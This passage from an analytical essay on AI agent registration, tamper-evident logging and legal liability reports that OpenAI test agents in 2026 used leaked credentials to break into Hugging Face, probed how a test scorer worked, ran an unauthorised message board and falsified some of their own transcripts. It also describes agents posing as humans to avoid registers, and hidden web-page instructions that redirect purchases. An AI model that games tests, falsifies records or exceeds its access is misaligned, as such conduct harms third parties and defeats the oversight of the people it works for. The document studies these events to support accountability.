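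Gottheimer's description of the bill goes further. The IANS report *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* quotes him as saying that it "puts a driver's license on every AI agent operating in this country". A licensing authority can issue and revoke driver's licences, and the police can stop unlicensed drivers. Voluntary standards for private inventories would not give any authority the power to license agents, revoke their licences or stop unlicensed ones.

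It is unclear whether either bill will pass. Warner introduced his on 21 July as its only sponsor, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee (U.S. Senate, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine later described it as still pending there. Gottheimer and Lawler announced theirs on 3 September. Sabin noted that day that other AI bills had made little progress in Congress.

Any bills still pending when Congress's two-year term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, so their sponsors may have to introduce them again. Democrats will have majorities in both chambers of the new Congress. In their *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) think voters have given lawmakers a mandate to act on AI, but find it unclear what form that action will take.

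### The European database

The European Union has enacted a registration duty, but it will cover relatively few AI agents. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires companies that supply AI systems for certain "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants, to register themselves and the system in an EU database before putting it on the market. The entry includes the supplier's contact details and the system's purpose. Most of the database is open to the public, but entries about policing, migration and border control go into a restricted section. A supplier that fails to register risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

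Amendments that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI in regulated products, so nobody can yet judge how well compulsory registration works.

A shopping AI agent would normally be outside the high-risk list, so the seller of the grinder would not find it in the database. A job applicant in Derek Mobley's position could find the company behind a screening tool if he knew which tool the employer had used. But the entry covers all copies of a product, and it would not connect the tool to his rejection. Private employers generally don't have to register that they use such a tool, although public authorities do.

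| Scheme | Who registers | What the entry holds | Who can read it | What follows from not registering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers (Chan and colleagues) | The deployer, for each running copy | Facts about the copy and the AI system behind it | People who deal with the AI system, and investigators | Others may decline to deal with it |
| AULA (Blycha and colleagues) | The people or companies responsible for the AI system | The AI system, the responsible persons and a link to its legal limits | At least the organisations that decide whether to admit it | Organisations should refuse it |
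| AI AGENT Act, June draft | The provider, including a user who runs her own AI agent | Left to the FTC | Left to the FTC, with standards for checking registration | No right of access to large platforms |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | The organisation whose systems the AI agent uses | An inventory of AI agents and who built and operates them | The organisation itself | Possible difficulty in winning federal contracts |
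| EU database | The supplier of a high-risk system, and public authorities that use one | Contact details, purpose and market status | The public, with a restricted section | A fine |

### How an AI agent could avoid registration

The easiest way around a register is for the AI agent to use its user's web browser and pass for a human customer. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the AI AGENT Act doesn't address agents that work this way. The bill is written for agents that use a separate interface built for them, so a provider could avoid the duties of registration by having its agent keep using the ordinary website.

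A law against AI agents disguising themselves as people could help. Ripon Advance reported in *Lee's bipartisan bill would create transparency standards to help thwart stealth bots* that Representative Laurel Lee introduced a bill in July 2026 (H.R. 9915) to ban bots that hide their identity or impersonate people. But the bill concerns bots that collect data from websites without permission, so as described, it would not stop an AI agent from posing as a human customer to buy a grinder.

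An AI agent that breaks into a system avoids registration even more easily, since it does not need anybody to accept its order. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI reported on 21 July that its agents were responsible. An entry for OpenAI in a public register would not have helped Hugging Face learn this sooner, because nothing in the attack pointed to OpenAI.

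Anyone can download an openly available model and run it on their own computer, so there may be no deployer to issue an identifier or check the user's identity. A register of models would lead to the developer, who may know nothing about that use. This is a good reason to register whoever operates the AI agent. Warner's draft does so by counting a user who runs her own AI agent as a provider. However, the FTC would have trouble finding thousands of private users who did not register.

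If an AI agent could copy itself to new computers without help, it might do so without any operator knowing. Blycha and colleagues regard unregistered AI agents that can replicate as a threat to economic stability, and cite an October 2026 report from the AI developer Anthropic which suggests that AI models may soon be able to replicate outside data centres. Registration offers little protection against this, because there would be nobody to register the new copy.

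### False entries, cost and privacy

Criminals can register too, under a false name or in the name of someone with no money. Checking each applicant's identity and finances would make this harder, but it would take time and cost honest applicants money. Warner's draft shows the trade-off. Self-attestation is cheap enough for a small business but gives a seller little reason to trust the entry. A review that takes up to 180 days gives the seller more reason, but no regulator could review every running copy this way. Claude and its seventeen copies, in the story about the home network, finished their work in twenty minutes.

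A sensible compromise is to check the provider or deployer carefully once, then let it automatically issue identifiers for the running copies of its agents. Tiered registration, which the legal scholar Kevin Werbach has proposed, could also keep costs down. For instance, an agent that only compares prices might need a simple entry, while one that can spend its user's money might need a verified owner and proof of insurance.

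Even a correct register entry can lead a seller to a real and solvent person who did not authorise the purchase. Someone may steal the credentials that connect an AI agent to its entry, or a web page may contain hidden instructions that make the agent buy something its user never wanted. Signed authorisations and logs are needed to establish what the user authorised.

Privacy is a reason to limit what the seller can see. If the café owner's AI agent showed the same identifier to every shop, the shops could combine their records and build a detailed picture of what she buys. A public register that included her name would make this worse. The seller only needs to know that the AI agent has a valid entry and that a court can obtain the name behind it if he has a claim. Number plates work roughly like this, since other drivers can read the number but the name is in an official register. The identifier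 could also change from shop to shop, as long as the registry could still trace each version to her. This would protect her from the shops, but the registry would still hold information valuable to a hacker or a prying government.

### When can third parties refuse unregistered AI agents?

A register can work even if not everyone who stays out of it is caught, as long as third parties refuse to deal with them. Blycha and colleagues want organisations to admit only registered AI agents. Under Warner's draft, a platform "may" deny access to an AI agent whose provider has not registered, but it does not have to.

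Whether a seller refuses unregistered AI agents depends on his profits and losses. Suppose he earns $40 on an order that goes well and loses $360 on one that nobody will pay for. He gains from accepting unregistered agents as long as fewer than one order in ten goes wrong. If registration lets him recover half of each loss, he loses only $180 on a bad order and can accept registered agents until about 18 per cent of their orders go wrong. He therefore has a reason to prefer registered agents even if no law requires registration, and this gives providers a reason to register their agents.

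Refusing to deal with unregistered AI agents works best when the agent needs something that the third party controls, such as goods on credit or access to a payment network. A bank, for example, can hold up a transfer until it has checked the register. Refusal also works better when the third party is large. A provider loses a great deal of business if a platform with 50 million customers excludes its AI agent, but if one small shop does so, the provider can sell through another.

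The seller also has to recognise an unregistered AI agent. If he can't distinguish it from a human customer, he can refuse it only by demanding proof from every customer, which would be expensive and would put off people buying a grinder themselves. A payment company can partly solve this problem by issuing cards specifically for AI agents and requiring registration for them, but an owner can get around the requirement by giving her AI agent her ordinary card details.

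Relying on third parties to refuse unregistered AI agents fails when the third party profits from a risk that falls on someone else. A shop may accept an unregistered agent's order if the payment is certain, even if the money came from a fraud on another customer. A legislature could make the shop share liability for harm that checking the register would have prevented.

A milder rule could apply to the seller's own losses. In the model of the Champagne fairs, the private judge heard complaints only from merchants who had first consulted his record. Similarly, a seller who knowingly accepted an unregistered AI agent could lose his claim against its user. This would give sellers a reason to check, but it would be unfair to small shops unless checking were quick, cheap and reliable. It also would not help a business like Hugging Face, which never agreed to deal with the AI agents that attacked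 it.

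## Who can supply a reliable record of what an AI agent did?

A register might lead the seller of the grinder to the café owner, but the two could still disagree about what happened. Suppose she says she set a limit of $500, and he says her AI agent ordered the grinder for $900 without mentioning a limit. A court would have to establish what she authorised the AI agent to do, what it did, and whether the evidence is complete, because somebody may have removed a message in which the AI agent told the seller about the limit.

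Evidence of what an AI agent was told to do may be useless for establishing what it did or whether the record is complete. An owner's signed instruction to spend at most $500 doesn't show what the agent ordered, and the seller's copy of the order doesn't show what the owner had told the agent. Having both documents doesn't show whether a third is missing.

### Who could keep the record?

The AI agent, its deployer, the seller and an independent body could each keep a record of the purchase. They differ in what they can see and what they might have reason to hide.

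| Record-keeper | What it can see | Why its record may be unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| The AI agent | Its own steps and reasoning | It may make mistakes, or conceal conduct that its instructions forbid |
| The deployer | The instructions, the AI agent's actions and its output | It may have to pay if the software was at fault |
| The third party | Only what reached its own systems | It may want payment or compensation |
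| An independent body | What the others send it or let it inspect | It may depend on them for fees or access |

The deployer usually has the fullest record, and the seller has one that the deployer can't edit. If the two records match, they are more convincing than a longer record from either party alone, since the two parties have different reasons to lie. Venetian investors had a similar advantage when they could check an agent's account against the register of the ship's scribe.

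### How a tamper-evident log works

A deployer can make its own log more trustworthy by using a hash function to make later changes detectable. A hash function is a calculation that turns any text into a short code. The same text always produces the same code, but changing one digit of the text produces a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same code.

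Suppose the deployer's log of the grinder purchase has four entries. The codes below are invented and have four characters each, while real ones typically have 64.

| Entry | What the deployer hashes | Resulting code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "10:02 Owner asks for a coffee grinder, at most $500" | 7c2e |
| 2 | "10:04 AI agent opens the seller's page" and the code 7c2e | b91a |
| 3 | "10:05 AI agent orders a grinder for $900" and the code b91a | 04d8 |
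| 4 | "10:06 Seller confirms the order" and the code 04d8 | e63f |

Each entry's code is used to compute the next one, so the last code, e63f, depends on all four entries. At 10:07 the deployer sends it to an outside party, such as a time-stamping service, which stores it with the time.

A month later the owner complains, and the deployer changes the limit in entry 1 to $1,000 to make it look as if its software had followed the limit. The code for entry 1 becomes 3af5, which changes every later code, and the last one becomes 58b0. Anyone who recalculates the codes and asks the outsider for the original last code, e63f, will see that the two do not match.

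Without the outsider, the deployer could replace all the codes along with the entry. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that when logs stay within the operator's own systems, an auditor still has to trust the operator. A deployer that publishes a code only once a day also has up to a day to rewrite its entries.

With a chain like this, the seller can check entry 3 against the published code only if he also sees every later entry. The deployer can avoid this by hashing each entry separately. It then combines the codes for entries 1 and 2, does the same for entries 3 and 4, and combines the two results into a single code, which it publishes. To prove entry 3, it gives the seller that entry, the code for entry 4 and the combined code for entries 1 and 2. He can then recalculate the published code without reading the other three entries. Computer scientists call this arrangement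 a Merkle tree. In a log of a million entries, he would need only about 20 codes to check one entry.

*NovaFabric* (2026), which seals the record of an AI agent's whole session in this way, traces the method to Haber and Stornetta's earlier work on time-stamping documents. Schneier and Kelsey later developed a way to protect log entries made before an intruder takes over a computer. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, uses Merkle trees across the internet.

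### What a sealed log can leave out

The codes will match if the deployer writes $480 in entry 3 before hashing it, or if the deployer never enters the order.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) proves that sealing a log cannot guarantee that it is complete. Suppose one AI agent stayed within its limits, and another did the same things plus one forbidden act, which its deployer left out of the log. The two logs would be identical, including their signatures and codes, so no check of the logs alone could tell the agents apart.

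The paper also cites an experiment on software that runs an AI agent and logs its own activity. The experimenters planted 28 omissions and fabrications in that log. A hash chain over the log detected none of them, while a log kept outside the software detected all 28. Because the faults were artificial, the result doesn't show how often real logs are wrong. An outside log can also capture only activity that passes through the point it monitors.

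The proof implies that one authentic record of a forbidden act, together with a complete list of the AI agent's permissions, is enough to show a breach, so a customer may win a lawsuit with that evidence. To show that no breach occurred, a deployer needs independent records that would have revealed one. Its own log isn't enough, however carefully it sealed the entries.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) protects the events that reach its recorder but explicitly does not try to ensure that the record is complete. *aiAuthZ* (2026) places the software that authorises an AI agent's actions on a separate machine. If the café's payment card worked only through a gateway of this kind, and the gateway logged each payment before allowing it, every purchase the AI agent made with that card would be recorded. The agent could still use another card if it found one.

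An auditor can also test a deployer's log by picking orders at random from sellers' records and checking whether the log includes them. If the log omits a share *s* of all orders, a sample of *n* orders has a chance of 1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ of including at least one missing order. When 5 per cent of orders are missing, a sample of 60 has about a 95 per cent chance of including one. When only one order in 10,000 is missing, a sample of 100 has about a 1 per cent chance. Sampling is therefore likely to expose a deployer that habitually omits orders, but unlikely to catch one that hid a single embarrassing act.

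### Proving what the principal authorised

The owner can make her instructions much harder to dispute by signing them digitally. She signs with a secret key, and anyone can use the matching public key to check that the signature belongs to that exact text. If the deployer changes $500 to $1,000, the check fails.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) sets out how an AI agent could carry proof of its authority. The method builds on OpenID Connect, the technology behind many "sign in with" buttons. The owner logs in with an identity provider, registers her AI agent there, and issues a "delegation token" that authorises the agent to carry out certain tasks for her. A seller can check this token and her identity token with the provider to learn who she is and that she delegated the task.

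Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) applies signed authorisations to shopping. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* uses a Checkout Mandate for what the AI agent is buying and a linked Payment Mandate for the payment. Each mandate has an open stage and a closed stage. The open Checkout Mandate contains the user's goals and limits before the order is final, and the closed one covers the final order. Under AP2, the merchant receives the Checkout Mandate.

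This could settle the argument over the grinder. If the seller had received an open mandate with a limit of $500, he could not reasonably have believed that the owner had agreed to pay $900. If she had signed one with a limit of $1,000, she would have trouble denying it later.

AP2's *Core Concepts* describes the resulting audit trail as "non-repudiable", meaning that signers cannot later deny having signed. That is too strong as a legal claim. A valid signature identifies the key used, but a thief may have used it, or the owner may have approved a screen she didn't understand. A signature also doesn't make a vague instruction precise.

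### Turning the other side into a witness

A signed mandate records what the AI agent was supposed to do, but the owner can get evidence of what it did from the businesses it dealt with. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that the service receiving an AI agent's request should sign a receipt for it. In the paper's protocol, called Sello, the service encrypts the receipt so that only the AI agent's owner can read it, then posts it in a public log. The owner finds her receipts by searching the log for the reference of the token that gave the AI agent its authority.

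The café owner could then discover the $900 order even if both the AI agent and its deployer concealed it. But the seller has his own interests and could have invented the order, so his signed receipt for $900 is weak evidence that the AI agent ordered anything. The receipt is strong evidence against the seller if he later demands $950.

A countersigned receipt is better. The AI agent's side signs the order and the seller signs the same document, so neither can change the price alone. The two could still collude, for example if the seller pays the deployer a secret commission. The owner's bank would have a separate record of how much she paid, but not of the commission.

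Receipts also require the other party to take part. A small shop may not have the software, and an AI agent that enters a system without permission won't ask for a receipt, so the victim of a break-in must rely on whatever its own systems recorded.

### How Hugging Face and OpenAI matched their records

The intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026 shows that separate records can be useful even when nobody has planned for them. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, through a monitoring system that uses AI to pick out suspicious signals. Its *Security incident disclosure* (Hugging Face, 2026) of 16 July said that the company had recorded more than 17,000 events and that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the attack. The company did not know which AI model the agents used.

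OpenAI, which ran the AI agents, knew even less. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to find out whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes how it then found evidence in its own systems. A security alert on 19 July led its staff to investigate some of its AI agents, and the next day the staff found Hugging Face login credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. Its own investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account.

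Hugging Face's records contained traces of the source, but the two companies had to cooperate and use OpenAI's files to confirm what those traces meant. If the AI agents had belonged to a criminal group, nobody would have called Hugging Face to compare credentials.

OpenAI had missed earlier evidence. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), it admits that in late May one of its teams saw AI agents using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand the significance of what the team had seen. Their staff rebuilt the affected system, which wiped the message board. So a company can have a record without the right people reading it, and a routine repair can destroy evidence before anyone knows it matters.

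### What the outside investigators could establish

OpenAI then asked for an outside review by METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

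They counted roughly 1,200 AI agents on the main message board, where the agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never released. Most of the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released.

Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts of what individual AI agents did and how they reasoned, so they could study motives that Hugging Face could only infer from outside. In a technical timeline quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, Hugging Face reconstructs about 17,600 actions and concludes that the agents wanted to steal the solutions to a test. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. Their explanation is more convincing because they had access to the agents'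 reasoning, though written reasoning is not a perfect guide to why an AI agent acts.

To check whether the transcripts were complete, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the AI agents that had written them. They estimated that the transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95 per cent of the board's relevant activity, but that missing passages left only a little over 90 per cent of it visible. OpenAI had first provided a much less complete set of about 285 transcripts, and supplied more after the investigators raised the problem.

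The investigators were less certain that the records were genuine. The AI agents had researched how to falsify their own transcripts, because they wrongly believed that the scorer would read them and fail them for cheating. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained false entries. All the cases the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot, but they couldn't rule out that some agents had later edited or deleted logs without leaving signs. The agents could do this even if everyone at OpenAI was honest, which is a good reason to keep logs where agents can't reach them.

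The terms of the review imposed other limits. OpenAI restricted it to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first signs in May and the AI agents' later actions inside OpenAI's network. The investigators could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the unreleased model. They had no mandate to judge OpenAI's safeguards or its handling of the incident, and they did not see OpenAI's report before publication.

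OpenAI could remove any non-public information from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*. The investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They also acknowledge another pressure, that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators in. A commenter on the LessWrong version objected that OpenAI received credit for an independent investigation while imposing very restrictive terms. The commenter wanted the kind of access that US transport accident investigators have, by law if necessary.

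That criticism is fair when it comes to who sets the terms. But the review produced evidence that OpenAI's critics would otherwise lack, and the company provided more data when the investigators asked. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR itself wants developers to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the findings.

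### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The supplier and the organisation using the system must each keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Authorities can demand access to the logs. These duties will apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

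The Act leaves the log with the supplier or user rather than a third party, and it doesn't require hash chains or outside publication. A job applicant who learns after a year that a screening tool rejected him unfairly may find that the employer has lawfully deleted the log. EU product liability law may allow courts to order disclosure of whatever remains.

These rules would not normally cover the café owner's AI agent. They also fit the Hugging Face case poorly, because the Act generally exempts the testing of AI systems before they go on the market. Since August 2025, the Act has separately required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to document and report serious incidents. But this duty is aimed at models on the European market, and OpenAI never released the model that did most of the damage.

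In the United States, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. It would require large developers to be able to shut down their AI systems. Virtualization Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026) points out that the posted draft dates from 13 July, before anyone had announced the Hugging Face breach, which the sponsors later cited as an example of the danger.

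The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require a developer to preserve a system's model weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and its telemetry (the data it generates about its operation) only after the Secretary of Homeland Security issued an emergency order. The developer would have no general duty to keep logs before then. News reports suggested that the bill's evidence requirements were broader. Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models*, for instance, mentions compulsory incident reports and the preservation of forensic records.

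The developer would have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of becoming aware of it. If OpenAI's 15 days had started on 20 July, its report would have been due on 4 August. By then a developer might have deleted logs in the ordinary course of business, and a government order to preserve them would come too late. The penalty for disobeying an emergency order, including its preservation duty, could reach $20 million a day.

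The Hugging Face attack probably would not have counted as a covered incident, because the bill excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's AI agents were taking a test. One could argue that the agents left the test when they entered another company's systems, particularly since the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. The bill would be clearer if the exception applied only while the effects stayed inside the test.

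The bill would let the Secretary subpoena documents and carry out inspections. But the audit it requires after an order would check whether the developer obeyed the order, not what caused the incident. Non-public information that developers submit would also be exempt from freedom of information laws, so a victim such as Hugging Face could not use those laws to obtain it. On 6 August, Lieu was still urging Congress to pass the bill that year (*'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

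Ordinary litigation fills part of the gap. US courts expect a company to keep relevant evidence once it can reasonably foresee a lawsuit, and can penalise it for destroying that evidence. Blycha and colleagues report that California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack and other alleged incidents. The duty begins only when a lawsuit is foreseeable, which in a case like OpenAI's may be weeks after the first relevant log entry.

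### Privacy, trade secrets and volume

If a law required deployers to keep everything for years, a hacker could steal records of the café owner's purchases, her messages and perhaps her staff's personal details. EU data protection law also forbids organisations to keep personal data for longer than they need it.

Tamper-evident logs reduce this conflict because the outsider needs only codes. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts the content of each event by default and lets the operator disclose one event without the rest. *aiAuthZ* can erase an entry's encrypted content but keep its place in the chain, so the remaining entries still pass the check. A court would then know that the erased entry existed but not what it contained. Codes can also give away predictable entries. Someone who suspects that the owner bought a grinder could hash "AI agent orders a grinder for" with each likely price until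 the result matched the code. The deployer can prevent this by adding a random secret number to the entry before hashing it.

Trade secrecy affected what METR could publish. OpenAI let it quote only thirty passages of the AI agents' reasoning verbatim, although the investigators' private report contained more than a hundred. OpenAI also withheld some details of how the unreleased model was trained. A developer's legitimate interest in keeping such details from competitors is a reason to limit what an investigator can publish, but not what the investigator can inspect. A court or regulator could give an independent expert full access under a duty of confidence and let the developer object to particular passages before publication.

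The volume of a log is harder to deal with, because somebody has to read it. The storage area that contained the message board had about 20 million files and directories, including 1.2 million for messages. Many transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments. Wijk and colleagues had to have AI agents do most of the reading, and these were based on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. The AI analysts made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were studying. The investigators saw no sign that the analysts lied but couldn't rule it out.

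Hugging Face had less trouble analyzing its smaller log. AI let it do in hours what would usually take days, but commercial AI models would not process the attack data, so it had to run an openly available one instead. A small business might be unable to run its own model or analyze a log that quickly.

A reasonable rule would require deployers to keep records longer when an AI agent's acts affect outsiders, as with payments, messages and access to other companies' systems, and to send the codes to someone else promptly. Deployers could delete the agent's reasoning and its harmless internal steps sooner, unless an incident occurred. This would lower the cost and protect users' privacy, but deployers would sometimes delete records that later turned out to matter. For example, the notes that OpenAI's AI agents left one another in May affected no outsider at the time, so this rule might have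 allowed them to be deleted early.

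## Who can be made to pay or be punished when an AI agent causes harm?

Even with a complete log of what the agent did, a victim who wants compensation needs a person or company to sue and a legal reason why that defendant should pay. The seller of the grinder could at least cite an order, but an AI agent can also harm people who never agreed to deal with it.

Suppose the café owner asks her AI agent to find a good price for coffee beans. The agent comes across a leaked password, uses it to read a coffee roaster's private price lists, and corrupts the roaster's order database. The roaster spends $30,000 on repairs and loses $50,000 in sales. OpenAI has acknowledged that its AI agents similarly got past access controls with exposed credentials they had found, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a law firm's overview of the subject. The roaster could try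 to sue the café owner, the deployer or the developer.

### Negligence

To win a negligence claim, the roaster must show that the defendant owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused a loss that the law compensates. US courts sometimes judge care with a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947 in a case about a drifting barge. Under this test, a defendant is careless if it omits a precaution whose cost (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by its size (L).

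Suppose a filter costing $20,000 a year would stop the deployer's AI agents from using passwords that their users did not supply. Without it, there is a one-in-two chance each year of an $80,000 loss. The expected loss (PL) is then $40,000 a year, which is more than the filter costs, so leaving it out is careless. But the roaster doesn't know these numbers. The deployer's test results would show how often its agents misuse passwords, and the roaster may need a court order to see them.

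It is also unclear how much supervision a court should expect. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told a Senate hearing in September 2026 that AI agents often do too much, too quickly, for humans to supervise them in detail (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). A deployer might argue that a court can't require supervision that is impossible. The roaster's best answer is that a company that can't watch its AI agents should limit what they can reach.

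Proving who or what caused harm can be difficult even when the damage is obvious. In May 2026, an attack involving hundreds of software packages forced RubyGems, a public registry of code, to stop accepting new users for a time. Dickinson Wright reports that independent researchers later linked the attack to OpenAI's AI agents, partly because some package names contained "oai". OpenAI said it was investigating. Such names are a reason to investigate, but anyone could have chosen them, so a court would want better evidence.

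A defendant might also argue that the AI agent acted independently and that nobody else caused the harm. Since January 2026, California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, enacted as AB 316, has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from asserting in defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. An analysis by the California Legislature gives the example of a developer or user who blames an AI system's independence after it misdiagnoses a patient.

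AB 316 removes one defense, but the roaster must still prove its claim. The deployer may dispute causation and foreseeability, or blame someone else. It could therefore argue that nobody could have expected a shopping agent to try a leaked password. This is close to the argument AB 316 forbids, but it concerns what the deployer could have known. It will become less believable as companies disclose more such incidents.

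Even if the deployer was careless, it may not owe the full $80,000. US courts often refuse to award negligence damages for purely financial losses. In 2019 the California Supreme Court rejected claims from businesses that had lost customers when a gas leak drove residents from a Los Angeles neighbourhood. The roaster has a better case than those businesses did if a court treats the corrupted database as damaged property. If the AI agent had only read the price lists, the roaster would probably have to rely on a claim other than negligence.

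### Defective products

Product liability shifts attention from the defendant's conduct to the product. Under US law, a manufacturer can be liable for defects in a product's manufacture, design or warnings. For a design defect, many courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the harm.

Courts have not settled whether software is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida let product liability claims against a chatbot company go forward. The AI LEAD Act, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley (Republican) and Dick Durbin (Democrat), would classify AI systems as products in such claims, according to Hawley's office (*Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*).

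The roaster would then have to show that a better design would have left its database alone. An AI agent may behave differently each time it gets the same task, so a single rerun would prove little. An expert could run the original and a modified version a thousand times each and compare how often they use leaked passwords. But the expert would need the version that caused the harm, and the deployer may have replaced it.

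The European Union has made product liability claims easier for consumers. Its new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. The manufacturer is liable for a defect even if it took reasonable care. The developer of a defective AI model inside someone else's product can be liable too, and the victim can claim the whole loss from either company.

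Suppose a woman uses an AI agent at home and it deletes her family photographs. Once she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it holds, with protection for trade secrets. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes this if she shows that the product failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent such harm, or that it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

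Even when the manufacturer discloses everything, the evidence may be too technical for the claimant to prove her case. If she faces excessive difficulty in proving the defect, the causal link or both, the court must presume whichever of these she shows is at least likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. It can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence.

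The directive would not help the roaster. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property or lost data. Property used exclusively for business doesn't count, nor does data used for professional purposes. The directive also excludes purely financial losses, so a consumer whose AI agent overpaid for a coffee grinder could not use it. Victims who can claim have three years to sue, and by then the company may lawfully have deleted the logs it could have disclosed as evidence.

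The European Commission also proposed rules to help victims prove fault when an AI system caused harm, but it withdrew them in 2025, so businesses like the roaster still depend on each member state's ordinary negligence law.

### Unfair practices and public nuisance

California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A court can order a company to stop such a practice and return money it took, but can't award damages. The roaster could seek an order against the deployer, but it couldn't recover its $80,000 under this law.

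A private claimant must also have lost money or property. This requirement matters in a lawsuit that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, filed against OpenAI in September 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face. California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026) reports that no AI agent has hacked LASST, as far as the group knows. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, decided to sue after Hugging Face indicated that it would not.

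LASST says the attack forced it to divert resources to educating regulators and the public, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar loss claimed by a doctors' association in 2023, so the argument has some chance. OpenAI calls the lawsuit "without merit".

A state attorney general can sue without having suffered a loss. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI on 16 November under the same law. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that he also alleges a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right that everyone shares. His office says OpenAI assured the public that its tests were under strict control while missing or ignoring signs that its AI agents had escaped. The state also says OpenAI has admitted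 losing control of its AI agents at least 80 times.

OpenAI replies that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI developer has found. Myrow (2026) notes in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* that the company also says it has found no other incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face. No court has yet tested either side's claims.

The penalties may be small. The Unfair Competition Law allows up to $2,500 per violation, so OpenAI would owe at most $200,000 for 80 incidents if a court counted each as one violation. An order to change how it tests its models could cost it far more. Stanford law professor Daniel Ho told Myrow that a judge could require better monitoring and that the lawsuit might produce a fuller account of what happened. A settlement before trial would make such an account less likely.

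In June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack, Florida sued OpenAI under a similar statute. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) also names Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, as a defendant. Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and OpenClassActions' *Florida Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT* explains that a violation is wilful if the defendant should have known its conduct was unfair or deceptive. That is much easier to prove than intent to break into a computer. However, the main allegation is that OpenAI misled people about ChatGPT's safety, so a developer that made no promises about safety would be harder to sue this way.

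### Breaking into a computer

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, looks like the natural basis for the roaster's claim. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a claimant like the roaster must prove that the defendant intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation, or exceeded its authorisation, and obtained information. The loss must also come to at least $5,000 within a year.

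The roaster can easily prove the loss, but it may not find anyone who intended the access. The café owner wanted cheap beans, and the deployer didn't know about the roaster. A separate CFAA offence covers reckless damage, but it also requires that the defendant intentionally accessed the computer.

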